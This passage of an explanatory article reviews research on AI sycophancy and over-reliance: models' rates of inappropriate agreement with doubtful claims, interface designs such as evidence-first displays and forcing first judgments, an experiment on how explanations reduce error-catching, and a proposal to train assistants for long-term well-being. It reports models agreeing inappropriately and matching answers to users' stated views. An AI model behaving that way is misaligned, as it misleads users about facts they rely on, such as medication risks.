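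The same researchers gave 14 finished models doubtful claims without any profile of the user. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero, so a very low rate is possible, at least on this test. The comparison can't show how much a company's written rules contributed, because the models also differed in size, age, data and training.

*Position* proposes that providers disclose what they optimise a model for and repeat the same tests after each major update. The repeated tests would show whether a new version had become more agreeable. Outsiders would also need to know what else the developer had changed before they could attribute the difference to a particular rule.

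### Helping users check

Some measures target the last link in the loop, the effect of the assistant's answers on how much people check. One is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that they can reduce over-reliance.

An interface that asks for a first judgment might not protect the man with the sore back. He would judge that ibuprofen is safe for him, and an assistant that agreed would make him more confident. If he typed his judgment into the chat, a sycophantic assistant could also match its answer to it. The interface should therefore hide the first judgment from the model until the model has answered.

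Another kind of interruption is to show the evidence before the answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool for food scientists that displays what the system found in a research database before revealing the AI's answer. They designed it after watching five people use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence. Some of them fixed on the answer or trusted the tables too readily. Six food scientists then tried the tool, and they inspected evidence before seeing the answer and traced some errors to their source. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors than they would have without it. Users also couldn't notice missing information unless they already knew it.

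Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of different kinds of supporting information. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a simple search method found to best match the answer. A third saw an explanation written by a language model.

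The paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers caught as a number in its text, but it follows from the other averages. Overall accuracy is

*A* = 0.7*r* + 0.3*d*

where *r* is the share of right answers that people accept and *d* is the share of wrong answers that they reject. The share of all answers accepted is

*C* = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

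*d* = 0.5 + (*A* − *C*) / 0.6

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the support, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
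| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in errors caught are much too large to be. People with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong answers they also accepted.

The experiment was a hard test for explanations because participants read that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. An honest checker would presumably mislead people less often. People given passages seemed to do slightly worse than people given the full text on questions whose answers drew on several parts of an article, though this difference wasn't statistically reliable.

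Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting information, so their results show how well each kind of information works for people who use it, but not how many people would. A short passage beside the answer may help more than the links that Yazan and colleagues' participants seldom opened, because readers see it without clicking.

Marking doubtful passages would save readers from checking everything if the marks were accurate. Shi and colleagues found that when a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance would be 50%. Marks based on such scores would miss many errors, and a reader might take an unmarked passage as safe. Some raters in Jain and colleagues' study relied on the checker despite its low confidence, which suggests that some people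 will ignore the marks.

Users can help weaken the loop by inviting disagreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The messages also differed in other ways, so adding "tell me if I'm wrong" may help less than these figures suggest. User profiles also made models more agreeable, so developers could leave profiles out when a question calls for a factual answer.

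### Would users choose what helps them?

A company that picks the interface its users rate most useful could lower the rate at which they catch errors. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people rated the AI explanation most useful, significantly above the full article, but they caught far fewer errors with the explanation. They found the full article the most work and the hardest to use.

But people sometimes like what helps them. The three passages were as easy to use as the explanation, and people caught at least as many errors with them as with the full article. The passages and the explanation also got similar usefulness ratings, and the difference could be chance. A company could find some designs that users both like and benefit from by planting errors and testing whether users catch them. Ratings alone would give it no reason to prefer the passages to the explanation.

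### Training for well-being

*Position* argues that changing the interface isn't enough if the model is still trained for quick approval, because the interface and the training will work against each other. It calls on providers to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose this mode themselves. They would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

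One example in the paper is a person who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeated over several weeks, it can keep the person from facing the situation. A rater who sees one answer at a time won't give it a lower rating for that.

The paper suggests three kinds of signal for training toward longer-term outcomes. The cheapest comes from scoring single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's perspective. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive signal comes from following users over time and comparing whole conversations by whether they led to regret or greater clarity. Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole.

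Well-being may be too hard to measure. The paper acknowledges that follow-up surveys are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but argues that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a good reason to try to measure well-being, but the measurements would still be imprecise.

Suppose a new mode raised life satisfaction by a twentieth of a standard deviation. By the usual rules for planning experiments (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level), a company would need

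2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

people in each group to detect the difference. A large company could easily recruit that many to compare two versions of an assistant. But the comparison would reveal almost nothing about which conversations had helped, which is what training needs to know. People who had become isolated or deluded might also be the least likely to answer a follow-up survey.

Another objection is that optimising for well-being is paternalistic, because someone has to decide what is good for the user. The paper responds that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to switch it off, but acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer people. Voluntary use also limits how much the mode could weaken the loop, since people who most enjoy being agreed with may be the least likely to choose it.

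The charge of paternalism is stronger in some conversations than in others. An assistant that tells the man with the sore back about the risk of bleeding gives him a fact he needs, and he can still decide what to take. An assistant that tries to talk someone out of a relationship because it predicts they would be happier alone is judging how that person should live.
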